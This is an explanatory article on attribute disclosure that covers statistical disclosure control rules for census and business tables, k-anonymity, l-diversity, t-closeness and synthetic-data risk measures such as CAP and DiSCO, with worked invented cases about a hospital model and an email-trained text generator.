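# Attribute disclosure from trained models: what official statistics, differential privacy and feature unlearning offer

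## What is attribute disclosure, and how can a trained model cause it?

Attribute disclosure occurs when someone uses a data release to learn a sensitive characteristic of a particular person or business, such as a diagnosis, an income, a home address or a firm's turnover. It can occur even if they cannot find the record that describes that person or business. The term comes from statistical disclosure control, a set of methods that national statistical offices developed to publish census tables and survey results without revealing individual respondents' answers. Researchers now also use the term for machine learning, because outsiders can learn about individuals from a released model that was trained on personal records.

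*Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for European statistical offices, describes a conflict between the obligation to publish as much detail as possible and the obligation to keep respondents' answers confidential. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) points out that an office could reduce the risk of disclosure to zero by publishing nothing. Publishing anything leaves some risk, so the practical work is to measure it and decide how much to accept.

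### Identity, attribute and membership disclosure

The handbook by Hundepool and colleagues defines disclosure as a person or organisation learning something new about another from released data. It distinguishes two types. Identity disclosure, or re-identification, means linking a released record to the person it describes. Attribute disclosure means linking a value, or an estimate of a value, to the person it belongs to.

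Machine-learning researchers have added membership disclosure, learning whether a particular person's data went into the release. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, a 2025 paper on privacy guarantees, says it has recently gained prominence because a membership test is quite often the only plausible attack when outsiders can only query a model. The paper ranks attribute disclosure as arguably the most serious of the three, on the ground that the other two violate privacy only when they lead to it. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) gives an example in which membership disclosure leads directly to attribute disclosure. If everyone in a model's training data has the same disease, anyone who establishes that a neighbour is among them learns the neighbour's diagnosis, even if the data contain no column for the disease.

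An outsider (the statistical literature says "intruder") usually starts from something they already know. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer separate direct identifiers such as passport numbers, which the publisher removes, from key variables such as age, gender and address. A key variable, or quasi-identifier, seldom singles a person out on its own, but several together may. *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) defines a key variable as one that appears in two datasets and so can be used to link their records. Which variables qualify therefore depends on what outsiders know. Before releasing individual records, an office writes down a "disclosure scenario", a set of realistic assumptions about an intruder's prior knowledge (sdcTools, *Microdata* chapter of the handbook's online edition). One such scenario assumes that the intruder is a nosy neighbour.

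The handbook's chapter on tables of counts, sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, uses an example of 16 residents of one area to show that identity and attribute disclosure can occur separately.

| Residents | Work part time | Work full time | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Divorced | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Married | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 3 | 13 | 16 |

All six married residents work full time, so anyone who knows that a woman lives in the area and is married can infer that she works full time, without working out which of the six she is. This is group disclosure, which is attribute disclosure that arises because everyone in an identifiable group has the same value.

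Only one divorced resident works part time. A colleague who knows both facts about him can pick out his cell with certainty, which is identification, but learns nothing new about him because the table has no other column. The resident himself learns that the other five divorced residents all work full time.

Identifying a person becomes dangerous when other data reveal more about them. In another of the chapter's examples, a table of 70 people by sex and marital status includes only one single woman. A second table adds hours worked and shows that she works 15 hours a week or less. sdcTools treats identification as a necessary first step for this sort of disclosure, where a cell contains only one person. Group disclosure does not require identification, and sdcTools calls it a much neglected threat.

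The disclosure about those six people came from the zero in the married row. Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues trace attribute disclosure in tables to empty cells, because an empty cell shows that nobody in the table has that combination of characteristics. Grouping people with similar records can fail to protect them for the same reason. Under k-anonymity, a rule for released records, at least k records must share each combination of key variables that appears, which caps the chance of a correct re-identification at 1 in k. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer note that if the k people all earn nearly the same salary, an intruder can still make a good guess at any one salary. To reduce this risk, later rules such as l-diversity require variety in the sensitive values within each group.

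### From Dalenius to the textbook definitions

In 1977, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius gave the first widely used formal definition of disclosure. A US government committee on which he sat reprinted it almost word for word in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978). The committee had found earlier definitions too narrow. Fellegi's, from 1972, required a user both to recognise somebody in the data and then to learn something about them.

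Dalenius considers a population, a survey of some part of it, the statistics S that the survey office releases, and any other information a reader may hold. Let D be some characteristic and D_K its value for a person K. Dalenius counts it as a disclosure when the release of S lets someone determine D_K "more accurately than is possible without access to S". This definition does not require recognising K, and it counts only the improvement over what an outsider could have guessed without the release.

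The definition is very broad. K need not have taken part in the survey, D need not be something the survey measured, and the improvement can be slight. In one of the committee's examples, all 30 recipients of a benefit in a county belong to one racial category. The committee classes this as an exact disclosure, although the table identifies none of the 30.

Neither Dalenius nor the committee wanted to forbid everything that the definition covers. The committee warned that demanding zero risk would end a large proportion of the releases then being made, and Dalenius thought that eliminating disclosure was "not operationally feasible" (quoted in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, 2017). Later writers have often turned his definition into a prohibition. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) sets his wording beside a well-known paraphrase,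 under which access to a statistical database should not enable anyone to learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, prints a similar sentence in quotation marks as Dalenius's own. The paraphrase adds a requirement that no disclosure occur, which is not part of Dalenius's definition. Dwork and Naor later proved that no informative release can meet this requirement if outsiders may hold arbitrary background knowledge.

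Textbooks then divided the broad idea into parts. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994) adopted three categories from Duncan and colleagues: identity disclosure, attribute disclosure, and "inferential disclosure", which keeps Dalenius's test of greater accuracy. The 2009 glossary gives two reasons why statistical offices mostly do not address inferential disclosure. People use statistics to infer relationships between variables, so an office that equated inference with disclosure could release nothing. Such inferences also describe aggregates and are often poor predictors of an individual's values.

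Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, writing for a review of the UK's government statistics, reject the distinction between attribute disclosure as certain and inferential disclosure as probable because, they argue, every disclosure carries some error. The current handbook's definition is closer to their view, since it includes an "estimated attribute value". The ambiguity may be tolerable for tables, where a row full of zeros looks quite different from a correlation. It is harder to avoid with a trained model, because a model that predicts a diagnosis produces only estimates.

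### What training does, and what an outsider can get

Training turns a collection of records into a set of numbers, the model's parameters. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, write the standard procedure as a minimisation:

θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + λΩ(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and each zᵢ is one training record, made up of features (say, age and postcode) and a label (say, a diagnosis). The loss ℓ measures how far the model's prediction for that record is from the true label. The regulariser λΩ(θ) commonly penalises extreme parameter values. Training searches for the θ that minimises the total. For a model that generates text, the features are the preceding words and the label is the next word. Each record adds one term to the sum, so when the same value recurs in many records, many terms push the parameters in the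 same direction.

The information an outsider can obtain depends on how the organisation provides the model. At minimum, the outsider receives a prediction, such as "diagnosis: yes". Many systems add a confidence score, such as 0.97, which shows how certain the prediction is. A text generator returns sentences, which may contain strings from the training data. Warnecke and colleagues cite work in which attackers extracted sensitive data from text completion systems through the ordinary interface. Someone who downloads the whole model has its parameters, so they can run as many queries as they like and compute gradients, which show how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. An open textbook from eCampusOntario describes attacks that use confidence scores and gradients to recover representative training samples.

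Domingo-Ferrer stresses that a reader of released data can see the values directly, whereas someone who holds a trained model has to mount an attack. He argues that the attacks in the literature work less well in real conditions than a first reading suggests. An attribute inference attack uses a model, together with what the attacker already knows about a person, to predict that person's unknown sensitive value. Domingo-Ferrer suggests that the most obvious method is to run a membership test for each candidate value, for example by testing whether a man's record was in the training data with diagnosis X, then with diagnosis Y.

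If the model predicts diagnoses, the attacker can also enter the man's age and postcode and read off the answer, without knowing whether he was in the training data. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on measuring the risks of synthetic data (artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones), notes that the risk of identity disclosure is typically low in fully synthetic data because no record is a literal copy of a person. It says attention has therefore shifted to attribute disclosure and to how well the data serve analysis. The same shift makes sense for a trained model, which contains no rows to link to anybody.

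### Two cases of a repeated value

A model can reveal a personal fact because it has learned a pattern that holds for a group, or because it has memorised training data, meaning that it has retained specific content beyond the general patterns it was meant to learn. Two invented cases illustrate the difference.

In case A, a hospital trains a model on 1,000 patient records to predict a diagnosis from age, sex and postcode. Thirty of the patients have the diagnosis, including all 12 men aged 40 to 44 in one postcode.

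| Case A | Diagnosis | No diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 40 to 44 in the postcode | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| All other patients | 18 | 970 | 988 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

An outsider who knew only the overall rate would give any patient a 3 per cent chance of having the diagnosis. If the model has fitted the pattern closely, the same outsider can enter "male, 42" and the postcode and get a near-certain prediction, so the model discloses the attribute much as the married row of the table did.

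In case B, a company trains a text generator on 10,000 emails, of which 50 contain one woman's home address. An outsider types her name and the beginning of a sentence about where she lives, and the model completes it with the address. Warnecke and colleagues motivate their work with similar examples, such as a celebrity's leaked address that appears in many social media posts, or names and telephone numbers that recur in an email conversation.

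Both cases involve a value repeated across records, which the outsider learns without finding a particular record. Deleting one record achieves very little, because 11 men with the same diagnosis remain in case A and 49 emails with the same address remain in case B. But the diagnosis is a shared value, which belongs to many people, while the address is a repeated personal value, which belongs to one person.

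That changes what a remedy has to do. Nobody who uses the email model for its intended purpose needs the woman's address, so the company can aim to remove it everywhere. Deleting all 50 emails would do that, but it would also remove everything else they contain, which is why Warnecke and colleagues object to removing whole records. In case A, the hospital may want the model to learn that the diagnosis is common among these men, since such a cluster could point to a local cause. Removing the diagnosis from all 12 records would falsify the data. The hospital can instead make the prediction less specific, for instance by using wider age bands or larger areas, but it then has to decide how much medical usefulness to give up.

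Domingo-Ferrer's sceptical argument also applies differently to cases A and B. He holds that membership attacks permit unequivocal conclusions only if the training data cover the whole population and everyone who matches the target's known characteristics has the same, or nearly the same, sensitive value. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) adds that if the data cover the whole population, membership is already known. Training data rarely meet both conditions, but they do for the 12 men in case A, because the records include every man of that age in the postcode. Case B needs neither condition, because the emails contain the name and address together, so the outsider doesn't have to match on age or postcode.

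Three approaches are relevant to these cases. Statistical offices check a planned release for groups and cells that would reveal a value, and then withhold figures (suppression), publish less detail (coarsening) or add random changes (noise infusion). Differential privacy places a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data, such as a record or all of one user's data, can change the probability of any output. A parameter called epsilon sets this limit. Feature unlearning changes a model after training so that it behaves as if chosen features or values had been missing from the training data or had been different.

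## How do statistical offices test a table for attribute disclosure?

Statistical offices publish two main kinds of table. A table of counts gives the number of people with each combination of characteristics, like the earlier table of marital status by hours worked. A magnitude table gives totals, such as the combined turnover of the mining companies in a region. The two kinds can reveal a person's or firm's data in different ways, so offices test them with different rules.

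### Tables of counts

Statistical offices usually test counts against a minimum frequency, or threshold. A cell fails if 0 < n < t, where n is its count and t is the threshold the office has chosen (Cox, *Disclosure Risk and Data Quality*, 2011). The rationale is that members of a larger group are more anonymous.

Ritchie (2022) argues in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* that three is the only minimum count with a logical justification. A count of one may reveal a unique person, whom readers can then link to other published figures. With a count of two, each person can subtract themselves and learn something about the other. With three, nobody can do this unless two of them cooperate.

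Many organisations nevertheless choose a higher threshold. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023), written for researchers who use its platform to analyse health records, raised its threshold to 7. Ritchie found thresholds from 3 to 30 among secure research facilities in the UK public sector alone.

In case A, the smallest non-zero count is the 12 men with the diagnosis, so the table passes a threshold of 10. Yet anyone who knows that a man belongs to that group learns his diagnosis. A threshold of 15 would block this table but not the same table with 20 men in the group. More generally, Cox notes that if everyone in a group larger than the threshold t falls into one category, disclosure is certain and the threshold rule does not detect it.

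Cox distinguishes two kinds of intruder. Someone on a "fishing expedition" wants to expose anyone, perhaps to embarrass the office, and starts from the small counts. In a "targeted intrusion", the intruder has a particular person in mind and knows which group that person belongs to. The risk is then s/n, where n is the size of the group and s is the number of its members with the sensitive value. Minimum-count thresholds protect against fishing but not against targeted intrusion. In one of Cox's examples, 90 people in a group of 100 share a value and none of the other non-zero counts is below 5. The table passes a threshold of 5, but an intruder who guessed that value for any member of the group would be right nine times in ten.

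The group-disclosure test compares each cell with the total of its row or column, and the table fails if any cell equals that total. Case A fails this test because all 12 men have the diagnosis.

An office could extend the test to near-certainty by setting a limit on s/n, but in case A the row for all other patients would also fail a limit of 90 per cent, because 970 of those 988 people (98 per cent) do not have the diagnosis. An outsider learns almost nothing new from that row, since 97 per cent of all the patients don't have the diagnosis either. To treat the two rows differently, the office would have to compare each with the overall rate.

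The threshold test and the group-disclosure test can each catch problems that the other misses. Suppose one of the 12 men did not have the diagnosis. The row would pass the exact group-disclosure test, but an outsider who guessed that each man had the diagnosis would be right about 11 of the 12, and the twelfth man could work out that all the others had it. The table would fail the threshold test because it contains a count of one.

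Some organisations treat zeros as small counts. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), a guide for researchers who use its linked health and survey data, bars every count below 10, including zero. Case A would fail that rule. Most threshold rules exempt zeros. Cox's reasons for this are that readers often know about them already and that they can matter to analysts, for instance in public health. Many zeros are also harmless, such as the number of economically active children under five. Cox nonetheless thought it a mistake to ignore group disclosure, and wrote in 2011 that offices' procedures still tended to do so. He traced the threshold rule to a time when staff prepared tables by hand and needed a rule they could apply the same way.

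Smith and Elliot (2008), in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Tables of Counts*, propose measuring risk as a probability instead of using a pass-fail threshold. They also focus on zeros, but point out that intruders can create new ones by subtracting people they already know from the counts. The "subtraction-attribution probability" is the chance that someone who knows a given number of randomly chosen people in the table can recover at least one zero.

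In a table of six people with cells of 2, 1 and 3, an intruder who knows one person recovers a zero only if that person is alone in a cell, which has a probability of 1/6. An intruder who knows two people could know any of 15 pairs. Five of these include the person who is alone, and one is the whole cell of 2, so the probability is 6/15, or 40 per cent. The probability rises to 70 per cent if the intruder knows three people and 100 per cent if they know four. Case A's table already contains a zero, so its score is 1 even if the intruder knows nobody.

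The method also works on tables that an office has already protected. Smith and Elliot simulated 1,200 small tables, averaging about 24 people each, and rounded every count to the nearest 5. In all but one of the tables, an intruder who knew two of the people had at most a 10 per cent chance of recovering a zero. The median chance for an intruder who knew ten people was between 40 and 50 per cent.

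Counting every zero is a strict standard, and Smith and Elliot concede that an empty cell in a table of thirty variables would probably interest nobody. They adopted the standard because they found narrower definitions arbitrary. For example, the US committee of 1978 did not count a table as disclosive if it showed that a county's 30 beneficiaries were 28 black people and 2 of "other" race, because two possibilities remained for each person. Readers would still learn that none of the 30 was white. Smith and Elliot reply that an office can always divide ethnicity into finer categories, so no answer is ever as narrow as it could be.

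### Totals such as business turnover

A total may disclose one contributor's figure even when it has many contributors. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, the European handbook's chapter on the subject, describes a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99 per cent of the turnover. The published total is very close to that company's figure, and its competitors will know which company it is. Offices therefore use "concentration rules", which depend on how much of the total comes from the largest contributors.

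In the formulas below, X is the cell total and x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions, from the largest down.

| Rule | The cell is unsafe when |
|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | it has fewer than n contributors, usually 3 |
| (n,k) dominance | x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X |
| p% | X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁ |
| Prior-posterior (p,q) | X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/q) × x₁ |

Suppose a cell shows a total turnover of 1,000, of which the largest firm contributes 700, the second largest 250, and the rest 50 together. The second-largest firm can subtract its own 250 from the total and conclude that the largest firm's turnover is at most 750. That estimate is 50, or 7.1 per cent, above the true figure of 700. The cell fails if p is 10, which requires an error of at least 70, but passes if p is 5, which requires at least 35.

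The office needs to check only this pair of firms, because no other contributor acting alone can estimate another's contribution as closely in percentage terms. The largest firm can subtract its own 700 from the total of 1,000 and infer that the second largest contributed at most 300, which is 20 per cent above the true figure. A reader who knows none of the contributions can infer only that the largest is at most 1,000, which is 43 per cent above the true figure.

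The p% rule therefore measures attribute disclosure directly. It assumes that the intruder knows which firm is the largest, and tests how accurately they can infer that firm's turnover. The parameter p sets how close an estimate must be before the office treats it as a disclosure.

Dominance rules measure this less well. *Producing Safe Tables*, a manual for the disclosure-control program τ-Argus, describes n = 3 and k = 70 as a common choice, which makes a cell unsafe if the three largest firms together contribute more than 70 per cent of it. Some offices have looked only at the largest firm. Under a (1,90) rule, the cell above is safe because 700 is less than 90 per cent of 1,000, yet the second-largest firm can estimate the 700 to within 7.1 per cent. In an example from sdcTools, the total is 100,000 and the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. That cell also passes the (1,90)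 rule, but the second firm can estimate the first firm's contribution to within 2 per cent.

A (2,k) rule accounts for the second-largest firm, but it can withhold cells unnecessarily. The value of k that corresponds to p = 10 is 100 × 100/110, or 90.9. In another of the chapter's examples, the total is 110,000 and the top two firms contribute 52,000 and 50,000. The second firm's best estimate of the first is 60,000, which is 15.4 per cent too high, so the cell is safe at p = 10. But the two firms together contribute 92.7 per cent of the total, so the cell fails the (2,90.9) rule. The results differ because the p% rule sets its margin as a share of the largest firm's value, whereas the (2,k) rule sets it as a share of the cell total. sdcTools recommends the p% rule as the more natural of the two.

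The prior-posterior rule also accounts for what the intruder knew before publication. It assumes that the second-largest firm can already estimate the combined contribution of the smaller firms to within q per cent. If q is 100, the rule is the same as the p% rule. If q is 50, the second-largest firm in the cell of 1,000 can estimate the smaller firms' 50 to within 25, and therefore the largest firm's 700 to within 25, or 3.6 per cent. With p at 5, the cell fails this rule, although it passed the p% rule.

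Offices must also decide what counts as one contributor. A company may report separately for several branches, and sdcTools warns that a cell can look safe when its three largest contributions all come from the same company. The office has to add those contributions together before applying the rule. Likewise, in Case B, if the company that trained the text generator counted emails, the woman's address would pass a threshold of 10 with 50 emails, even though all 50 concern one person.

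sdcTools calls it "absolutely essential" to keep the parameters of these rules secret, and a small change to the worked example shows why. Let the smaller firms contribute 100 instead of 50, so that the total is 1,050 and the cell passes at p = 10. The second-largest firm subtracts its 250 and gets an upper limit of 800, which is 14 per cent too high. If it knows that p is 10, it also knows that 800 must exceed the true value by at least 10 per cent. Dividing 800 by 1.1 gives a new upper limit of 727, only 4 per cent above the true 700.

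### The checks on the UK's 2021 census tables

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes its current checks for England and Wales in *Protecting personal data in Census 2021 results* (2023). An online table builder lets anyone choose variables and areas. Software then tests the table separately for each area and releases it only for the areas that pass. In earlier censuses, a table that was too risky in some areas was usually unavailable for any area.

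| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Marginal minimum | No very small row or column totals (value unpublished) |
| Marginal dominance | At least 20 people outside a variable's most common category |
| Zeros | At least 40% of cells not empty |
| Attribute disclosures | No "excessive number" of apparent cases (limit unpublished) |
| Sparsity | If under half the cells are non-zero, at least half of those must be above 1 |
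| Number of cells | On average, at least one person per cell |
| Number of variables | Up to four for the smallest areas, five for larger ones |

If these checks applied to case A, the four-cell table would fail marginal dominance because only 12 patients fall outside the larger row. This failure does not depend on the diagnosis and would also occur if only six of the 12 men had it. The attribute-disclosure check does concern the diagnosis, but it limits the number of apparent disclosures in a table, so a table with just one might pass, depending on the limit.

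ONS can tolerate some apparent disclosures because it has already swapped some households between areas and makes small random changes to the counts, so a row in which everyone seems to have the same value may not be accurate. The UK Statistics Authority's *Annex A. Transparency of SDC methods and parameters* (2022), a paper on the plans for these checks, explains that an intruder who knew ONS had swapped x per cent of households could treat an apparent disclosure as having a (100 − x) per cent chance of being correct. ONS later reported that it had changed the location of between 7 and 10 per cent of households. If swapping were the only protection, an apparent disclosure would therefore be at least 90 per cent likely to be correct. The random changes to the counts add further doubt. However, ONS directed swapping at households with rare characteristics, so it probably does less to protect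 people in a larger group who all have the same value.

According to the 2022 paper, ONS publishes the rules because anyone who requested enough tables could work out most of them from what the system released. It keeps two of the limits private because they are looser for some variables that ONS used to choose households for swapping, and publishing them could help an intruder work out which households ONS had probably not swapped. For a similar reason, ONS does not tell users which check their table failed.

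### What the tests assume about the intruder

For business totals, offices test what a competitor could work out. sdcTools assumes that this competitor knows who the largest contributors are but knows the size of only its own contribution. An office can adapt the p% rule to a group of firms that pool their figures, or to a financial adviser who works for several firms, but it usually can't tell which cells are exposed to these risks. The chapter gives the example of a cell of 100 companies, 99 of which must publish their figures because they are listed on the stock market. Anyone could subtract those 99 figures from the total to get the last company's figure, but an office that guarded against this everywhere would have to withhold every cell with fewer than 101 contributors.

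For counts, the group-disclosure test assumes that the intruder knows that the person is in the table and which row they belong to. That is reasonable for a census, which covers nearly everyone. A survey covers only a sample, so the intruder needs private knowledge that a particular person or business took part. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* calls this "response knowledge". In case A, as in a census, the intruder needs only a man's age and address.

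Most of these rules also apply to only one table or cell at a time, although an intruder can subtract one published table from another. Cox notes that a company may contribute to many cells, and that a full check would have to cover every combination of cells a reader could compute. He calls this a daunting task even with modern computers.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Ritchie argues that thresholds above three are conventions. He traces the popularity of ten to a research laboratory at ONS, which adopted it in 2003. Simulations its staff had run, now lost, suggested that the risk of exposing small counts by subtraction became negligible once the threshold was above five. They chose ten because one researcher already used it and a straw poll of other users found it acceptable. According to Ritchie, other organisations then copied it, and it remains popular because it is already widely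 used.

He tested thresholds from 3 to 30 on simulated data and three real datasets, measuring how often someone could recover a small count by comparing two tables. The result depended on how he defined failure. Higher thresholds helped when failure meant exposing a count of 1 or 2. In one set of simulations with 500 records, the share of runs that exposed no such count rose from 5 per cent at a threshold of 3 to 33 per cent at 10 and 52 per cent at 30.

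When failure meant recovering any count below the threshold, raising the threshold could increase the failure rate. In another set of simulations, with 5,000 records, runs almost never failed at thresholds of 3 and 10, but half failed at a threshold of 30. The increase is partly due to the definition, since more counts fall below 30 than below 10. But the risk also has a real reason to rise, because a reader may be able to recover each extra withheld count from a total in another table. Ritchie found no threshold at which the risk dropped sharply.

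Smith and Elliot argue more broadly that most methods arbitrarily define some feature of a table as unsafe without measuring how likely an intruder is to succeed.

Offices and their advisers defend the thresholds on practical grounds. Ritchie reports that many practitioners think a threshold of three leaves too little margin for error, particularly when they can't foresee what other tables will appear. Offices also cite public confidence. According to sdcTools, people who see many small counts may conclude that the office has not protected their data and be less willing to answer the next survey. Shlomo quotes Fellegi's 1972 remark that keeping the public's trust is "literally a question of life or death" for statistical offices. ONS gives perception as one reason for limiting tables full of ones and zeros.

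Offices can also correct a poor initial choice of parameters. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer say offices usually choose parameters by rule of thumb, measure the remaining risk, and tighten the parameters if the risk is too high. ONS tried its census rules on sample datasets and planned tests in which people would act as intruders.

These arguments justify setting the threshold somewhat above three, but not at ten in particular. The choice of p is also a judgement, but an office can state what its choice means. If it sets p at 10, no firm in the cell should be able to use its own figure and the published total to estimate another firm's turnover to within 10 per cent. A threshold of ten offers the men in case A no similar assurance, because it does not limit how accurately an outsider can infer their diagnosis.

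## How is attribute disclosure measured in released records and synthetic data?

Many organisations release microdata, files with one row per person, after removing names and other direct identifiers. Researchers have proposed measures of what such files reveal, often in response to weaknesses in earlier measures. The more recent ones are for synthetic data, which a trained model generates, so they are also a natural starting point for testing other kinds of model.

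### k-anonymity and uniform groups

The k-anonymity rule requires at least k records to share each combination of key variables, to stop people from linking a release to other data. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues describe a well-known case in which Latanya Sweeney matched the Massachusetts voter register to supposedly anonymous medical records by sex, date of birth and postcode, and found the governor's records. Publishers meet the rule by making the key variables less precise, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges, until every combination has at least k records.

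Suppose the hospital in case A releases its 1,000 records in two groups, the men aged 40 to 44 in the postcode and everyone else. The smaller group has 12 members, so the release is 12-anonymous. An intruder looking for one man's record has a 1 in 12 chance of picking the right one, but learns that he has the diagnosis anyway, because all 12 records contain it.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack. They estimate how often it would succeed by chance in a dataset of 60,000 people, divided into groups of five, with three possible values for the sensitive attribute. If the values are equally common and unrelated to the key variables, the probability that all five members of a group share a value is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would be uniform, exposing about 740 people. In case A the diagnosis is related to age, sex and postcode, so uniform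 groups are more likely than in this calculation.

k-anonymity also assumes that each person has one record, so in case B it would fail in the same way as a minimum count: the woman's 50 emails would look like a group of 50 people.

### l-diversity and the skewness attack

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity, which requires each group to have at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) described three versions of l-diversity in *t-Closeness*. In the table, p(s) is the share of a group with value s, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the counts of each value, from most to least common.

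| Version | Requirement | The 12 men | The other 988 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | At least l different values | Fail for l = 2 | Pass for l = 2 |
| Entropy | −Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l | Fail for any l above 1 | Pass only up to l = 1.09 |
| Recursive (c,l) | r₁ < c(r_l + … + r_m) | Fail for l = 2, whatever c is | Pass for l = 2 if c is above 53.9 |

All three versions detect the problem with the 12 men, but they can be needlessly difficult to satisfy. Distinct 2-diversity would require every group to include at least one of the 30 patients with the diagnosis, so the hospital could have no more than 30 groups. The hospital cannot satisfy the entropy version for l = 2 with any grouping, because the diagnosis is too rare in the dataset as a whole.

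Li and colleagues give the example of a virus test with 10,000 results, of which 1 per cent are positive. They argue that a group with only negative results does not need diversity, because its members would not mind others knowing that they are like 99 per cent of the population.

Li and colleagues also show that a diverse group can still reveal a lot about its members. If half of a group tested positive, the group satisfies 2-diversity, but an outsider would now give each member a 50 per cent chance of being positive instead of 1 per cent. They call this a skewness attack. Because l-diversity measures only how mixed the values are, it rates a group with 49 positive results and one negative the same as a group with one positive and 49 negative.

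### t-closeness

Li and colleagues' alternative, t-closeness, compares each group with the whole dataset. It requires the distance between the two distributions of the sensitive attribute to be no more than a threshold t. A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of the group with value i, and qᵢ is the share of the whole dataset with that value. If there are only two values, D is the difference between the group's rate and the overall rate. In the virus example, the group with 49 positive results has a distance of 0.97, and the group with one positive result has a distance of 0.01.

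In case A, the distance is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 for the 12 men and about 0.01 for everyone else. t-closeness therefore separates the two rows that a simple limit on percentages would treat alike. If one of the 12 men does not have the diagnosis, the group satisfies distinct 2-diversity, but its distance is still high, at 0.89.

Li and colleagues justify this comparison by dividing what an observer learns into two steps. The observer first learns the overall distribution, and then the distribution in a particular person's group. t-closeness limits only what the observer learns in the second step, because any useful release reveals the overall distribution.

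Some values are also closer in meaning than others. If the members of a group have gastric ulcers, gastritis or stomach cancer, the group is diverse, but it still reveals that each of them has a stomach problem. Li and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, given a distance between each pair of values. By this measure, a group with salaries of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 is further from the overall distribution than a group whose salaries are spread across the range. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the result is the same as before.

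t-closeness has the disadvantage of weakening the relationship between the key variables and the sensitive attribute. Li and colleagues consider this necessary, but in case A that relationship may be medically important. To satisfy t = 0.1, the hospital would have to merge the 12 men into a group of at least 93 people, even if none of the others had the diagnosis. Researchers could then no longer see that the diagnosis affects all the men of that age in the postcode.

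### Correct attribution probability

In *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection*, Hu and Bowen (2023) explain that an organisation creates synthetic data by fitting a model to confidential records and drawing new records from that model. In fully synthetic data, the model generates every value. A synthetic man of 42 in the postcode will probably have the diagnosis if the model has learned the pattern, even though he is not one of the 12 patients.

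Researchers measure attribute disclosure risk in synthetic data by testing how well the data predict real people's values. Checking whether groups in the synthetic file are uniform is not enough, because a group may be uniform there but mixed in the real data.

In 2014, Mark Elliot proposed a measure called correct attribution probability (CAP). It assumes that an intruder knows a person's key variables and looks up the synthetic records that match them. The person's CAP is the share of those records that have the person's true value:

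CAP = (matching synthetic records with the true value) / (all matching synthetic records)

Suppose a synthetic version of case A reproduces the proportions in both groups exactly. Each of the 12 men has a CAP of 1, compared with a baseline of 0.03 for someone who knows only the overall rate. The 18 other patients with the diagnosis have a CAP of 18/988, or 0.02, slightly below the same baseline. The 970 patients without the diagnosis have a CAP of 0.98, compared with a baseline of 0.97.

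### DiSCO

Researchers first used the average CAP across a dataset. Raab (2024) reports in *Privacy risk from synthetic data* that participants in a synthetic data challenge objected to this average because it might measure the data's usefulness rather than their privacy risk. A later version, TCAP, counts only cases in which all the matching synthetic records agree.

Raab's own measure, DiSCO, stands for "Disclosive in Synthetic, Correct in Original". She demonstrates it on a survey of 5,000 people in Poland, using sex, age, region and size of town to infer each person's depression score. In the first of five synthetic datasets:

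1. 64.9 per cent of the real people had at least one matching synthetic record.
2. For 34.2 per cent, all the matching records had the same depression score.
3. For 9.5 per cent, that score was also correct. This is the DiSCO figure.

In the original data, the same four variables determined the depression score of 53.3 per cent of people, so the synthetic data gave considerable protection.

DiSCO's denominator includes everyone in the original data, while TCAP's includes only people who reach step 2. TCAP therefore measures how often an intruder who sees a unanimous answer is right. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2024), in *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data*, report averages of 28.6 per cent for TCAP and 9.2 per cent for DiSCO on the depression score. They prefer DiSCO partly because it falls when an organisation releases fewer synthetic records, while TCAP hardly changes.

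For case A, DiSCO is 1.2 per cent, because the synthetic records are unanimous and correct only for the 12 men. DiSCO requires unanimity, so it would fall to zero if one of the 12 matching synthetic records lacked the diagnosis, even though the other 11 would still show it correctly.

DiSCO can also be high when an intruder learns very little. In the Polish survey, it was 52.1 per cent for a question about working abroad, but 89 per cent of respondents had answered "no". When Raab excluded that answer, DiSCO fell to 2.5 per cent. The software she and her colleagues developed warns users when one common answer accounts for most of the apparent disclosures. It also checks for predictable relationships with a key variable. For example, 91 of the 92 respondents aged 19 were single.

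Raab also considered counting only people who are unique in the original data as a quick way to remove such cases, which would have reduced DiSCO to zero in case A. Raab and colleagues say they tried this in an earlier version of the software but abandoned it because it could miss small groups whose members all have the same value.

### Disclosure as a classification problem

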